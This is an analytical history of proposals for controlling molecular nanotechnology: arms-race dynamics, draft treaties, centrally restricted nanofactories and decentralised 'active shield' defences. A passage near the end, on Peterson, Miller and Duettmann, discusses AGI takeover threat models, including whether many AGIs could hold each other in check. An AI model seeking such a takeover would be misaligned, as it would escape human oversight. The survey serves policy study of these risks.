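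These odds depend heavily on the assumption that a generation takes fifteen minutes. If it took a day, a two-hour delay would give the rival only about 6 per cent more machines. Gubrud expected early systems to be slower and to need controlled surroundings, such as vats of fluid, and more specialised raw materials. The alarming figures therefore apply to a mature technology.

The doubling also stops when a country runs out of matter or energy, which Gubrud thought might happen within a few hours. If both countries have the same resources, the late starter reaches the limit two hours after its rival, and the two are equal again. The 256-to-one advantage is therefore temporary and matters only if the leader can use it before its rival catches up. The leader would first have to turn its manufacturing machines into finished weapons. Gubrud allowed minutes to hours for each stage and thought a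 complete build-up might take as little as a day.

The calculation also assumes that both countries begin with equal stocks. A country with 256 times as many machines as its rival could start two hours late and still be level. This would give cautious governments a reason to keep large stocks of nanofactories, which would alarm their neighbours.

Nuclear weapons also complicate the odds, because a country far behind in new weapons could still threaten to destroy its rival's cities. Gubrud took this threat seriously but expected it to weaken, because assemblers could dig deep shelters for a whole population and build interceptors in almost any number, and swarms of sensors would make it impossible to hide missile submarines. A frightened nuclear power might respond by building hundreds of thousands or even millions of warheads.

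In his view, even equal arsenals would not keep the peace, because forces at sea and in orbit would be in close contact. An attacker could strike everywhere at once, while the victim's warning signals could travel no faster than light and would take more time to process. As each side added weapons, the distance between opponents would shrink, leaving less time to react. This argument is the most speculative part of the paper, because it depends on weapons that nobody has designed. The argument about doubling is simpler and does not depend on this one.

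### Could inspectors have checked?

Gubrud recognized that people could easily dismiss a ban on using assemblers to make weapons as impossible to verify. He replied that the main danger was the quantity of arms a country could produce, and that inspectors could check whether a country was producing arms in large quantities or preparing the facilities to do so. Under his proposal, each country would let its treaty partners keep agreed monitoring systems on its territory.

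A treaty like this could succeed even if some nanofactories stayed hidden, as long as it exposed large build-ups in time. Ten researchers with a hidden machine could break the rules without threatening any country's army. The 99.99 per cent argument therefore does not apply to such a treaty.

However, if a build-up takes only a day, as Gubrud's own figures suggest, an inspector who visits once a month will probably miss it, and even continuous monitoring might provide only a few hours' warning. Looking for preparations would help as long as the factories needed vats and special materials. But Gubrud expected advanced systems to take their raw materials from the environment and build any special facilities as needed, which would leave inspectors little to look for. His treaty would therefore have worked best in the early years of the technology.

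A treaty would also have needed political goodwill. Gubrud warned that even ordinary threats of force might lead countries to abandon a weak treaty in a serious crisis. He also noted that public support for arms control comes mainly from fear of war, so it is lowest when relations are good and negotiators could achieve the most.

As a first step beyond continued nuclear disarmament, he proposed a global treaty against placing or testing weapons in orbit and against targeting objects in space from the ground. He also wanted countries to settle their claims to the resources of the oceans and outer space before technology made those resources worth fighting over. He thought only an integrated international security system could prevent war in the long run, though countries would keep their own domestic laws.

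A treaty suits a world in which molecular manufacturing is a large national project. A programme that costs billions of dollars needs buildings, suppliers and many skilled staff, all of which foreign intelligence services can look for. The evader in the Foresight drafters' argument against a ban might have none of these. Both descriptions could be right at different times, since control would be easiest before the first machine worked. At that stage, a treaty between a few governments could have covered almost everyone capable of building the machine. The drafters overlooked this early period when they argued against a ban.

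### Howard's two "inner space" treaties

Howard, who edited the journal *Disarmament Diplomacy*, modeled his proposal for "inner space", the world of atoms and molecules, on the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. He drafted two versions of a treaty because he believed that governments would have to choose between regulating nanotechnology and abolishing it, and that no treaty could combine the two.

The first version copies the Outer Space Treaty almost clause by clause. It would have let all countries pursue nanotechnology for peaceful purposes and let military staff take part in peaceful research, but banned countries from developing, testing or deploying any nanotechnological weapon. Governments would have had to authorise and supervise private companies, pay for any damage abroad and warn others of dangerous discoveries. Every nanotechnology facility would have been open to inspectors from other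 member countries.

The second version would have banned all nanotechnology, civilian and military. A new Organisation for the Prohibition of Nanotechnology would have run a worldwide verification system and could have referred offenders to the United Nations Security Council. Members would have been subject to challenge inspections, which other countries can demand when they suspect cheating. Howard's draft describes nanotechnology as "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". He took these words from the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, who had used them in 1949 to oppose the hydrogen bomb, which the United States later built.

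The second version is far too broad. Howard defined its subject as engineering matter at the atomic and molecular scale, so it would have banned the nanoscale materials already on sale along with machines nobody had built. The US Congress had just approved $604.4 million for nanotechnology research, and few governments would have closed such programmes to prevent a hypothetical danger. Howard himself expected the money and jobs at stake to make regulation much more likely than abolition.

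The first version is more realistic, but its inspection clause, which comes from rules for bases on the Moon, would have required inspectors to give reasonable notice before a visit. Notice is sensible for a lunar base, which nobody can move or disguise in a few days, but the owner of a nanofactory could delete a weapon design in seconds. Challenge inspections would have been more useful, but Howard left the details to an annex that he did not write.

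He offered both drafts only to stimulate debate and thought there was no realistic chance of early negotiations. One reason was that nobody could write precise rules before the technology had taken shape, but governments that waited until then might be too late. He pointed out that the Conference on Disarmament, the permanent negotiating forum in Geneva, had listed new types of weapons of mass destruction among its topics since 1978, but it was deadlocked.

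### Altmann's limits on particular weapons

In a footnote, Altmann, a physicist at the University of Dortmund, called the inner space treaty "not very convincing". He preferred to identify the most dangerous military uses and limit them through preventive arms control, which means agreeing on limits before anyone deploys a weapon. He pointed to the Cold War, when hydrogen bombs, long-range missiles and multiple-warhead missiles made the military situation more dangerous. Once countries had deployed these weapons, they found it very difficult to agree on reductions.

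His method begins with a scientific study of the technology and a study of its possible military uses. The next step is to judge each use against three groups of criteria. The first covers dangers to arms-control treaties and the laws of war, as well as any use in weapons of mass destruction. The second covers military stability, arms races and the spread of weapons to other countries. The third covers harm to people, the environment and society, mainly in peacetime. If a use does badly, the final step is to devise a limit and a way to verify compliance.

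Altmann thought molecular manufacturing was possible in principle and deserved serious attention, but he left it out of the 2005 report for reasons of space. His recommendations there cover military uses of nanotechnology in the broad sense, most of which he expected to be at least ten years away. Altmann proposed limits in seven areas:

| Area | What he would have banned or limited | What he would have left free |
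|---|---|---|
| Scattered sensors | Self-contained sensors smaller than 3 to 5 cm | Small sensors built into larger equipment |
| Conventional weapons | Metal-free small arms and ammunition; missiles shorter than 0.2 to 0.5 m | Fireworks and rockets that carry rescue lines to ships |
| Changes to the human body | A ten-year moratorium on implants and other changes without a direct medical purpose | Medical treatment |
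| Armed robots | Reusable armed vehicles without a crew | Unarmed military robots, in limited numbers |
| Very small robots | Mobile robots smaller than 0.2 to 0.5 m, military or civilian | Exceptions for surgery, inspecting pipes, and exploring damaged buildings or other planets |
| Space | All space weapons | Small satellites for other purposes, with inspections |
| Chemical and biological weapons | New agents made possible by nanotechnology, under the existing treaties | Civilian laboratories, with inspections |

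Most of these limits depend on features an inspector can see. Altmann deliberately defined small robots by their size and ability to move, ignoring their software and internal parts, so an inspector with a ruler, and occasionally a microscope, could decide whether a device was legal. This improves on Howard's drafts because inspectors don't have to judge what the owner of a machine intends to do with it.

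Inspection fails where the danger depends on software. If countries would not ban armed robots, Altmann wanted them at least to agree that a human must decide when to fire. He admitted that nobody could verify this rule in practice, because an army could easily change the software after the inspectors left. The rule would still set a standard for judging an army's conduct afterwards, as most of the laws of war do. A nanofactory would be hard to inspect for the same reason, since its output depends on a design file.

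Simple limits also restrict many harmless things. The ban on very small robots would have applied to toys and hobbyists' machines as well as weapons, with only a few exceptions. Altmann accepted this because he thought tiny robots would be ideal for spying, sabotage and murder. Governments with growing robotics industries might not have agreed.

He also proposed a way to close the legal gap that Reynolds's students had described. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemicals that harm living things, and its member countries could issue an agreed interpretation extending the ban to artificial agents smaller than a cell, even if they caused harm mechanically or by heat. A similar statement could extend the biological weapons treaty to artificial microbes. This would probably have been the easiest of his proposals to adopt, because it would not have needed a new treaty.

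Much depended on the United States, which by Altmann's estimate spent four to ten times as much on military nanotechnology as the rest of the world combined. He concluded that it could hold back from the most dangerous uses for a considerable time without falling behind, which would leave time to negotiate binding agreements. If the United States refused to join, other countries could go ahead without it, as they had with the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines. Such a treaty might have put political pressure on the United States, but would not have bound it.

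Altmann reached a conclusion close to Gubrud's. To control small and widespread technologies, inspectors would need the kind of access that tax and safety inspectors have within a country. Armed forces depend on secrecy and would strongly resist this. He therefore doubted that countries could keep relying on national armed forces for their security, and hoped that stronger international law would gradually replace them.

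### A naval officer's comparison

Vandermolen, a US Navy intelligence officer, compared three strategies for molecular manufacturing in an article in the *Air & Space Power Journal*: a total ban, leaving development to the market, and international regulation. He expected that a country with the technology could build up its forces within weeks or months. That is much slower than Gubrud's figure of a day but still faster than diplomats usually work.

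His main objection to a ban was that too many people would want to break it. Only certain kinds of organisation want biological weapons, whereas almost everyone would want a machine that could produce clean water, reliable power and inexpensive houses. Poor countries would have to give up the most under a ban, because they had the most to gain from the technology. Inspectors would also find it hard to catch offenders, because there would be no rare materials to detect.

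This is a better argument than the one about the 0.01 per cent, because it explains why evasion would spread. But it applies to a ban on the technology, and is much weaker against the limits that Gubrud and Altmann proposed, since a country could give up metal-free guns or armed satellites and still have clean water.

Vandermolen thought that leaving development to the market was even riskier than a ban. He allowed that research might stall and the danger never arise. Otherwise, he expected several programmes to succeed and compete, and the leader to be unwilling to accept rules that reduced its advantage. He called this "a strategy of hope" and compared it to giving every country nuclear reactors on the assumption that nobody would build a bomb.

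He preferred regulation by an international organisation, based on a plan from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. The organisation would develop a nanofactory with built-in restrictions and distribute copies around the world, starting with the poorest regions. It would prohibit all other molecular manufacturing equipment. People could then enjoy most of the benefits without building uncontrolled machines.

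Vandermolen admitted that some groups would still hide their projects, and that hackers everywhere would try to break the restrictions. His plan shares the main weakness of a ban, since inspectors would have just as much trouble finding a secret laboratory. Fewer people would have a reason to cheat than under a ban, and the organisation would already have the technology if it needed to respond to somebody who did. But the organisation would have to finish its nanofactory before any competitor, so the plan would begin with a race to build the technology it was meant to control.

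## Should control have rested with one authority or with many defenders?

Vandermolen borrowed the plan from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), which wanted one international body to control what every nanofactory could build. The plan depended on trusting whoever administered it. Drexler had proposed a different kind of protection in 1986, a standing defence that would find and disable dangerous machines, whoever had made them. His proposal depended on the defence being faster than the attack.

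### A factory that builds only approved designs

Earlier writers on regulation had mostly asked how tightly to restrict nanotechnology, from a complete ban to no rules at all. *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, 2003) treated nanofactories and their products as separate problems. A nanofactory can make weapons or more nanofactories, but a car made in one cannot copy itself or make anything else, so a regulator can judge it like any other car. Phoenix and Treder argued that it would be safe to let anyone own a nanofactory if every nanofactory could build only approved products.

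They imagined a machine about the size of a microwave oven. Its tiny fabricators would be fixed inside the case, and all instructions would pass through a single interface, where the designers would put the restrictions. The machine could build a copy of itself on request, and the copy would have the same restrictions.

The simplest nanofactory would hold a fixed set of safe designs and be unable to receive more. Phoenix and Treder thought this fairly reliable but not very useful, and someone might still take the machine apart and reprogram it. They preferred a permanent link to a central controller, which would have to approve every job. The controller could add designs, learn of tampering as it happened, and switch off every machine of a particular model if somebody found a flaw in it. A nanofactory that lost its connection could disable itself permanently.

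Digital signatures would keep out unapproved designs. The central library would use a secret key to calculate a code from each design file, and the nanofactory would check the code before starting work. If anyone changed the design, the code would no longer match it, and nobody without the key could calculate a new one. Phoenix and Treder pointed out that smart cards and digital phones already used similar cryptography.

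Designers would work with ready-made blocks about 1,000 atoms along each side. Each block would contain about a billion atoms but be several times smaller than a bacterium. It could contain a motor or a computer but no machinery for positioning molecules. Designers could therefore combine blocks into almost anything except a new kind of nanofactory. Phoenix and Treder thought even children could safely invent robots this way. Designers of more powerful products would need an engineering certificate, and anything able to manipulate chemicals would need careful control from the design stage on.

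### One order for a bicycle

Suppose an engineer designs a folding bicycle on a screen from the standard blocks, and her neighbour wants one. Software checks whether the frame is strong enough and how much energy and computing power the design contains. While the engineer is still improving the design, the central library lets only her build it.

She then submits the bicycle for approval. Phoenix and Treder expected automatic analysis to be enough for many products made with simplified design kits, and most others to need a safety assessment like today's. She decides whether to charge a fee, and governments can specify where people may make the bicycle. The library signs the file and adds it to a global catalogue.

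When her neighbour chooses the bicycle, his nanofactory sends a request to the central controller. The controller checks that he has paid and that his country allows the design. His nanofactory then checks the signature and builds the bicycle. For a surgical instrument, the controller might also require a request from a doctor.

If the user loads a pistol design he found elsewhere, the nanofactory will not start because the design lacks the required signature. If he opens the case to bypass the check, the machine will report the attempt, and Phoenix and Treder expected the police to arrest him immediately. But he can order a second nanofactory for his brother, because the nanofactory is itself an approved product.

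### Who would run the controller?

On 21 October 2003, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) called for an international administration of molecular nanotechnology, an idea Treder had already presented at an academic conference in Darmstadt. In its press release, *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003), CRN said it believed that no existing body could manage all the benefits and risks. "We don't need it today," Treder said of the new administration, but he warned that creating it would take time.

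The conference paper, "Three Systems of Ethics", applied a theory that Phoenix had set out in an essay for Nanotechnology Now in November 2002. He took two of the systems from the writer Jane Jacobs, who had distinguished the Guardian ethics of governments and police forces from the Commercial ethics of traders. He added a third, Information ethics, for things that people can copy freely, and credited the idea to Pat Gratton.

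| System | What it suits | Typical rules | Its part in running molecular manufacturing | The danger if it ruled alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | Defending against loss | Obey orders, avoid trade, use force and deception when necessary | Policing, inspections, bans on weapons | Repression |
| Commercial | Trading to mutual benefit | Be honest and efficient, keep contracts, compete | Developing and selling products | Exploitation, and neglect of people who cannot pay |
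| Information | Sharing what costs nothing to copy | Publish everything, ignore ownership, avoid force | Designing products and giving them away | Anarchy |

Phoenix (2002), in *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology*, argued that no organisation could follow all of these rules at once. Taking money for a favour is ordinary business for a shopkeeper but bribery for a policeman. American companies once sent violent men to break strikes, which Phoenix saw as traders using a guardian method. He blamed the fall of the Soviet Union largely on its use of guardian rules for trade and information.

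He had already proposed an institution to fit the theory in *Administering Nanotechnology*, a post on the Foresight Institute's discussion site. This "interlateral organization" would have one branch for each of the three systems. Each branch would work out its own policy, and the three would then negotiate a compromise. The organisation would inspect military programmes, certify products and developers, and settle disputes over matters such as whether nanofactories could make mind-altering drugs.

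Phoenix compared this arrangement to the checks and balances in the United States government, but he gave no rule for breaking a deadlock and asked readers to help with the details. Deadlock would be likely on the most important questions, because guardians would want to withhold many of the designs that the Information branch wanted to publish. If someone discovered a flaw in the nanofactories, the organisation might have only hours to act.

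Treder thought creating the administration might take twenty years. KurzweilAI's *CRN Calls for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003) also quotes him as saying the technology might arrive in ten or fifteen. If both estimates had been right, an institution begun in 2003 would have been ready five to ten years after the first nanofactory. CRN therefore wanted governments to start at once.

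### The case for a single early programme

CRN's April 2003 report, as quoted by KurzweilAI, concluded that an "early, closely guarded, international development program" to build the first nanofactory would probably keep the most control in the long run. Phoenix and Treder argued that once anyone had succeeded, a second, independent project would be far easier and far more dangerous than the first. They concluded that the first developer should distribute restricted nanofactories so widely that few people would have a reason to start another project.

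CRN's two recommendations conflicted. An early programme would bring the first nanofactory sooner and leave less time to build the institution meant to run it. But if the programme waited for the institution, somebody else might build a nanofactory first. The most plausible solution would have been for the governments funding the programme to turn its management into the permanent administration.

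The entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt proposed a treaty that would give an organisation called IntelRep exclusive worldwide rights to produce self-replicating machines. Any country or company could join, and IntelRep would fund itself by selling the products to its members for resale. In return, member countries would let it monitor companies working on molecular nanotechnology within their borders.

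Governments would have had a clear commercial reason to join IntelRep. But a monopoly earns more by keeping prices high, and high prices would have encouraged the black market that CRN feared. IntelRep would also have broken Phoenix's rule against mixing ethical systems, since the same body would have both policed and sold the technology.

### Four ways the scheme could fail

Phoenix and Treder thought engineers could make the nanofactory's controls "virtually unbreakable". The controls would have to be nearly perfect, because anyone who got round them could build an unrestricted nanofactory and give away copies that the central controller could not switch off. Phoenix and Treder cited Drexler's estimate that a tabletop factory could duplicate itself in an hour. At that rate, one unrestricted machine could become more than 16 million in a day, if its owners could supply the materials and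 power.

The number of legal machines makes this worse. If a billion households owned nanofactories, and each machine had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of having its controls broken, the chance of at least one break in a year would be about 63 per cent. Phoenix and Treder noted that companies would soon use the same cryptographic methods to protect music and films from copying. Hackers had already broken the protection on DVDs in 1999, which gave reason to doubt that such methods would hold.

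A nanofactory permanently linked to its controller would be harder to hack than a DVD, because a hacker can practise on a disc in private, whereas each failed attack on a nanofactory would alert the police. But if nanofactories permanently disabled themselves whenever they lost contact, an earthquake that cut the network would leave people without them just when they needed emergency supplies. Engineers could let the machines work offline for a few days, but thieves would then have that long to try to hack a stolen one.

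A rival programme would escape these controls. Phoenix and Treder hoped that cheap legal nanofactories would remove the motive for one. This is plausible for a country that wants houses and clean water, but much less so for an army, which would want the weapons that legal nanofactories could not make. In his 2005 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Treder admitted that such programmes would be harder to track than nuclear ones. CRN also wanted to monitor research leading to the technology, but its inspectors would have faced the same difficulties as inspectors under the proposed treaties.

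CRN thought more carefully about the black market. Phoenix believed nobody could prevent smuggling, so he proposed reducing demand. Everyone should have access to legal machines that were as capable as possible, and designers should be free to give their products away, preferably with no tax or royalty added. This would probably have satisfied most people, but it would have left the customers who wanted weapons or other banned products, and CRN most needed to stop them.

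The administrator might also abuse its position. It would know where every nanofactory was and what its owner made, and it could switch any of them off. Once ordinary factories had closed, this would give it power over nearly everything people used. CRN warned in its April 2003 report that attempts at control might lead to abusive restrictions, and Treder and Phoenix later listed "worldwide oppressive governance" among the possible catastrophes.

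CRN proposed to prevent abuse by dividing power between bodies with different ethics. Yet Phoenix also wanted a nanotechnology police with broad powers to use force against random people or property, and said it was crucial that they be incorruptible. He hoped that the Guardian rules against trade and in favour of exclusiveness would keep them honest. Those rules might prevent bribery, but they would not stop a police force that wanted to rule, and neither of the other branches could resist it. Anyone who captured the central controller, by hacking or in a coup, would gain the same power, just as an intruder could take over the transmitter in a broadcast architecture.

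### What CRN's founders thought later

Treder (2008), in *Nanotechnology and the Potential for Global Governance*, recalled that most people had dismissed CRN's ideas of 2003 as unachievable, ill-advised or both. He was now "cautiously optimistic", partly because policy advisers wanted governments to do more to assess the risks of existing nanotechnology, which might lead to common international standards. Support was also growing for the "Responsibility to Protect", the principle that other countries may intervene when a government fails to protect its own people. Burma's ruling generals were then obstructing aid after a natural disaster, and there was serious talk of a United Nations intervention.

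Neither trend was strong evidence. A government can accept safety rules for nanoscale materials without giving up any control over its weapons, and the intervention in Burma never took place. Treder himself now allowed that an international administration might not be necessary. In November, he used his column, *Center for Responsible Nanotechnology*, to welcome a British royal commission's warning that developing new governance arrangements might take decades. The warning was consistent with his own estimate of twenty years, but five of those years had already passed.

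Phoenix changed his mind more clearly. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), he compared two ways the technology might develop. A government could run a secret programme like the Manhattan Project and might succeed within ten years, or hobbyists and academics could develop the technology openly and piece by piece. He now considered the open route safer because it would be more gradual, would lack a military component and would be less likely to give one country a decisive lead. According to the notes, this reversed his previous position.

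The open route would make a central administration much harder to establish. An international programme could build restrictions into the first nanofactory before anyone else had one, whereas hobbyists working in public would spread the necessary knowledge at every step. Phoenix was not certain that the open route was safe, and wanted a group of experts to consider whether the technology was too dangerous to develop openly. He also thought that attacking with nanofactory-built weapons would be much easier than defending against them. If he was right, the case for relying on many defenders, the main alternative to central control, would be weaker too.

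### Active shields and immune systems

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler instead proposed the active shield, a standing defensive system with built-in limits on its use for attack. Small machines throughout the environment would work like white blood cells, finding hostile replicators and disabling them before they could multiply. The 2006 version of the Foresight Guidelines called the same idea an "immune system".

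A shield would not depend on knowing who had built a machine or whether anyone had approved it, so it could protect people against a smuggled nanofactory or a secret laboratory, the two cases that CRN's controller could not reach. Freitas and Merkle compared such defences to fire protection. Households have extinguishers, hotels have sprinklers, fire brigades handle larger fires, and aircraft drop retardant on burning forests. These measures work against arson as well as accidents if the equipment is already in place.

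Freitas and Merkle believed effective countermeasures were feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. Like Vandermolen, they thought a ban on research would leave law-abiding groups without a defence.

### How soon would anyone notice?

A defence of this kind works only if somebody detects the attack in time. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) tried to estimate how fast runaway replicators could consume the living world. He listed several limits on their speed, including how quickly they could spread, the energy and chemical elements they would need, the resistance of living ecosystems, and heat, which was the most useful limit for a defender.

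Freitas assumed that replicators would need about 100 megajoules of energy per kilogram of material converted, and that almost all of this energy would become heat. The dry mass of all living things is about 10¹⁵ kilograms, so converting it at that rate would release about 10²³ joules, roughly what the Earth absorbs from the Sun in ten days. Replicators that finished in one day would give off heat about ten times as fast as the Earth absorbs sunlight.

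Slower replicators would be harder to detect because they would give off less heat. But Freitas calculated that replicators that warmed the planet by only about 4°C would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere. He concluded that careful monitoring would give early warning in all the cases he examined, leaving time to deploy defences. Replicators would therefore be unlikely to turn the biosphere to dust in days, as Drexler had feared in 1986, unless somebody designed them to use far less energy.

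Defenders would not have all 20 months to respond, however, because something that grows by doubling is small for most of its history. Replicators that had consumed a thousandth of the biosphere would need only ten more doublings to consume the rest. Defenders would have to find local outbreaks long before the whole planet grew warmer, which would require sensors almost everywhere.

In addition to defences, Freitas called for an immediate international moratorium on experiments with artificial life in non-biological hardware. He defined artificial life as autonomous replicators that forage for their materials. He exempted computer simulations because defenders would need them to prepare.

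Members of the Extropians' mailing list discussed Freitas's paper in May 2000. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked him for bringing numbers to a debate that had mostly dealt in generalities, but had a number of concerns about the analysis. A reply on the same list, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, objected that countries would fight with aircraft made of diamond-like materials, and then with huge numbers of nuclear weapons, well before anyone could release replicators to consume the biosphere. The reply also argued that even if Freitas was right in every detail, it did not follow that there was a safe path to nanotechnology.

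This objection is convincing. Freitas showed that one kind of attack would be easy to notice, because it would have to convert an enormous mass of living material, which would give off heat. An army building missiles underground would give off far less, so governments would have to detect the build-up by other means.

### A defence that turns on its owners

Bill Joy thought a shield against replicators would be as bad as the replicators themselves. Freitas and Merkle report that in late 2000 he complained that such a shield seemed "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone trying to deploy it. An active shield would need machines throughout the environment that could recognise other machines and destroy them. A fault in their recognition software could make them attack medical devices or one another, much as the immune system sometimes attacks healthy tissue. If the defenders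 copied themselves to keep up with an attack, they would also be replicators loose in the environment, which the shield was meant to prevent.

Drexler's built-in limits were supposed to prevent misuse of the machines that made up a defensive shield. A machine might, for example, be unable to move far or to attack anything that was not replicating. But an attacker could exploit each limit to avoid the shield, and a government that controlled the machines could replace them with ones that lacked the limits. Other countries would have trouble telling a shield from preparations for war.

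Freitas and Merkle replied that a world without defences would have nothing to stop an attack once it began. They also noted that by late 2003 Joy wanted to "give the good guys a head start". This differed considerably from his earlier call for relinquishment, but it did not answer his objection to the shield, because a head start helps only if the people who have it build a defence they can keep under control.

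### Peterson, Miller and Duettmann on many defenders

Two participants in the 1999 Monterey workshop, Christine Peterson and the computer scientist Mark Miller, returned to these problems more than a decade after CRN's proposal. With Allison Duettmann, also of the Foresight Institute, they wrote *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, about reducing the risks of nanotechnology and AGI without relying on a central authority. They thought both technologies called for much the same kind of protection. In their view, a world safe from nanotechnology attacks would already be safe from biological ones, because advanced nanotechnology could do anything a biological weapon could. Likewise, a world safe from hostile AGI would already be safe from ordinary hackers.

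They accepted that detecting hostile nanotechnology would require monitoring comparable to that of a surveillance state. Top-down surveillance tends to lead to abuse, and letting citizens watch the government in return would limit abuses but destroy privacy. They preferred an automatic, decentralised network that would reveal nothing to anyone unless somebody crossed an agreed tripwire. Their precedent was ThinThread, an American intelligence system that encrypted information about individuals unless a judge found probable cause to connect the target with a serious crime. The government cancelled it shortly before the 11 September 2001 attacks.

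Peterson and colleagues wanted this network to guide an active shield. The watchers would also monitor each other and take immediate physical action against any that malfunctioned. To earn public trust, engineers would design the system openly, and all participating countries would switch it on at the same time. People could design and simulate the defences before anyone could build them, so there might be time to reach an agreement.

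The completed shield would hold an effective monopoly of force, which makes it similar to CRN's administration and to what Nick Bostrom called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. But nobody would be in charge of the shield, which would protect people against a corrupt administrator while making a mistake in the agreed rules harder to correct.

Peterson and colleagues acknowledged the plan's main weakness. Advance designs that helped countries prepare a shared defence would also help them prepare an attack, and whoever could build first might strike before the defence was ready. Even if nobody wanted a war, each country would have a reason to attack out of fear that another was about to. "We see no simple answer to this challenge," they wrote. Gubrud had described the same pressure two decades earlier, which was why he wanted a single security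 system.

The shield, like CRN's nanofactories, would also need computers that an enemy could not take over. Peterson and colleagues believed that most of the necessary techniques dated from the 1960s and 1970s. One of them, capability-based security, gives each program access only to what it needs for its task. These techniques were hard to get adopted because the world had built trillions of dollars' worth of software on insecure foundations. They wrote that a security measure costing even 3 per cent more than the insecure alternative was very unlikely to spread.

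Their best example of a secure system was seL4, an operating system core that its designers had mathematically proved secure. Such a proof holds however intelligent the attacker is, so they expected it to hold against AGI as well. But it assumes that the hardware works as described, and they thought American intelligence had probably already ordered chip makers to install secret trap doors. CRN's claim that nanofactory controls could be virtually unbreakable looks optimistic by comparison.

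Peterson and colleagues opposed any plan to build one supremely powerful AGI with the right goals, which they compared to looking for a benevolent dictator. They argued that if people could control the first AGI well enough to choose its goals, they could also prevent it from taking over. They thought it would be better to give many AGIs to many different owners and let them hold each other in check. The drafters of the United States Constitution had faced a similar problem and tried to prevent tyranny rather than design a perfect government.

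They supported this by observing that civilisation already contains superintelligent entities, namely corporations and states, and has survived them. But corporations and states consist of people, who can refuse orders, leak secrets or go on strike, and Gubrud had warned that AGI would remove this restraint. The argument also works best if AGI develops slowly in many places, but Peterson and colleagues agreed with Bostrom that a sudden takeoff was more likely. In that case, the argument would require the first developer to share its advantage with competitors almost immediately.

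They foresaw another problem even if the balance held. Civilisation serves people because they have something to offer in exchange, and once AGI could do every job better, human skills would be worth little or nothing. They revived Drexler's proposal for an "Inheritance Day", on which everyone alive would receive an equal share of the unclaimed resources of space. Most of each share would go into a trust that released it gradually, because few people have managed wealth before. Ownership would give people an income after their labour had lost its value, but only if something stopped stronger parties from taking the property. Drexler had relied on active shields for that as well.

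## What became of the nanotechnology proposals?

Governments adopted none of the larger proposals. They signed no treaty on molecular manufacturing and set up no international body to run it, and nobody has built an active shield. Public spending on nanotechnology grew quickly, but it went to nanoscale materials and related research, and regulators focused on those too. Officials had little reason to plan for nanofactories while prominent chemists doubted that anyone could build one.

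### Who took up the Guidelines?

The Foresight drafters wanted funders of nanotechnology research to endorse and adopt the Guidelines. Zyvex supported them in 2000, and Freitas and Merkle backed them in their 2004 book. In his 2006 history of the Guidelines, Jacobstein lists several events where supporters presented them, including a Stanford University colloquium in January 2000, a National Academy of Sciences workshop in February 2005 and an Aspen Institute seminar that July. He names no funder or government that had adopted them.

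Jacobstein wrote that explicit discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation "made acceptance difficult", but he did not say who had objected. Funders probably saw little to gain from signing. Most of their grant holders worked on products such as coatings, sensors and drugs, so rules about replicators would hardly have affected their work. Signing would also have put the funder's name beside a warning about runaway machines. Jacobstein thought the drafters had achieved another aim, starting a useful discussion among policymakers, researchers and the public.

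The Foresight Institute also tried to influence technical standards. *Foresight's Standards for Molecular Nanosystems* describes how the institute's representative, David Forrest, joined the American group advising the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) on nanotechnology in 2005. He worked on the definition of "nanosystems" and referred his colleagues to Drexler's original definition. Three years later, ISO had still not ratified a definition of "nanotechnology" itself. Given this pace, Treder's estimate that an international administration might take twenty years to create looks reasonable, or even optimistic.

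The treaty proposals had no visible effect on policy either. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler thought that governments could probably control access to nanofactories with policies like those for nuclear weapons, but that no policy then in place could effectively stop a country from developing its own.

### Policy turned to particles

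The National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), the US government's research programme, defined nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres, where materials often behave in unusual ways. In *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a report on molecular manufacturing, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) pointed out that the broad sense of "nanotechnology" includes carbon nanotubes, folded DNA and scanning microscopes, none of which can build large products to order.

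Khushf reported that Drexler had tried to persuade the NNI to include molecular manufacturing in its research. The NNI defined nanotechnology so broadly that it could spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year without funding molecular manufacturing. Federal spending was due to reach $849 million in fiscal year 2004, and some researchers redescribed their projects to qualify for a share. By 2015 the NNI's budget was more than $1.5 billion.

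Khushf supported the NNI's approach. He thought it would be unfortunate if public debate centred on assemblers, which were at best on the edge of what scientists were doing. These priorities were sensible in 2004, when workers were already handling nanoscale particles and nobody had an assembler. But they meant that the official ethics programme would spend little time on the problems that worried Gubrud and CRN.

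Environmental groups disagreed about what they were opposing. The ETC Group, which had helped keep genetically modified organisms out of Europe, took Drexler's vision seriously and wanted nanotechnology research halted. Greenpeace was much more sceptical about assemblers.

In 2004, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering published a joint report. Open Philanthropy quotes its statement that the two academies had "seen no evidence of the possibility of such nanoscale machines" in peer-reviewed literature. Their review of the subject was limited to two pages, which cited one debate between Drexler and Smalley, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of the Harvard chemist George Whitesides. Their criticism also seemed aimed at a machine that could make any object, which Drexler said he had never proposed.

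Governments later regulated particles as Jacobstein had expected, by extending existing laws. Since 2013 the European Union has required cosmetics makers to mark nanomaterials with the word "nano" in ingredient lists, and since 2020 it has required companies registering chemicals to supply specific information about nanoscale forms. These rules would not stop the owner of a nanofactory from making weapons.

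### Drexler against Smalley

Smalley set out his objections in *Scientific American* in September 2001. He argued that a chemical reaction involves several atoms at once, so an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control them all, and the fingers would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, he wrote, because atoms would bond to them and the machine could not release them.

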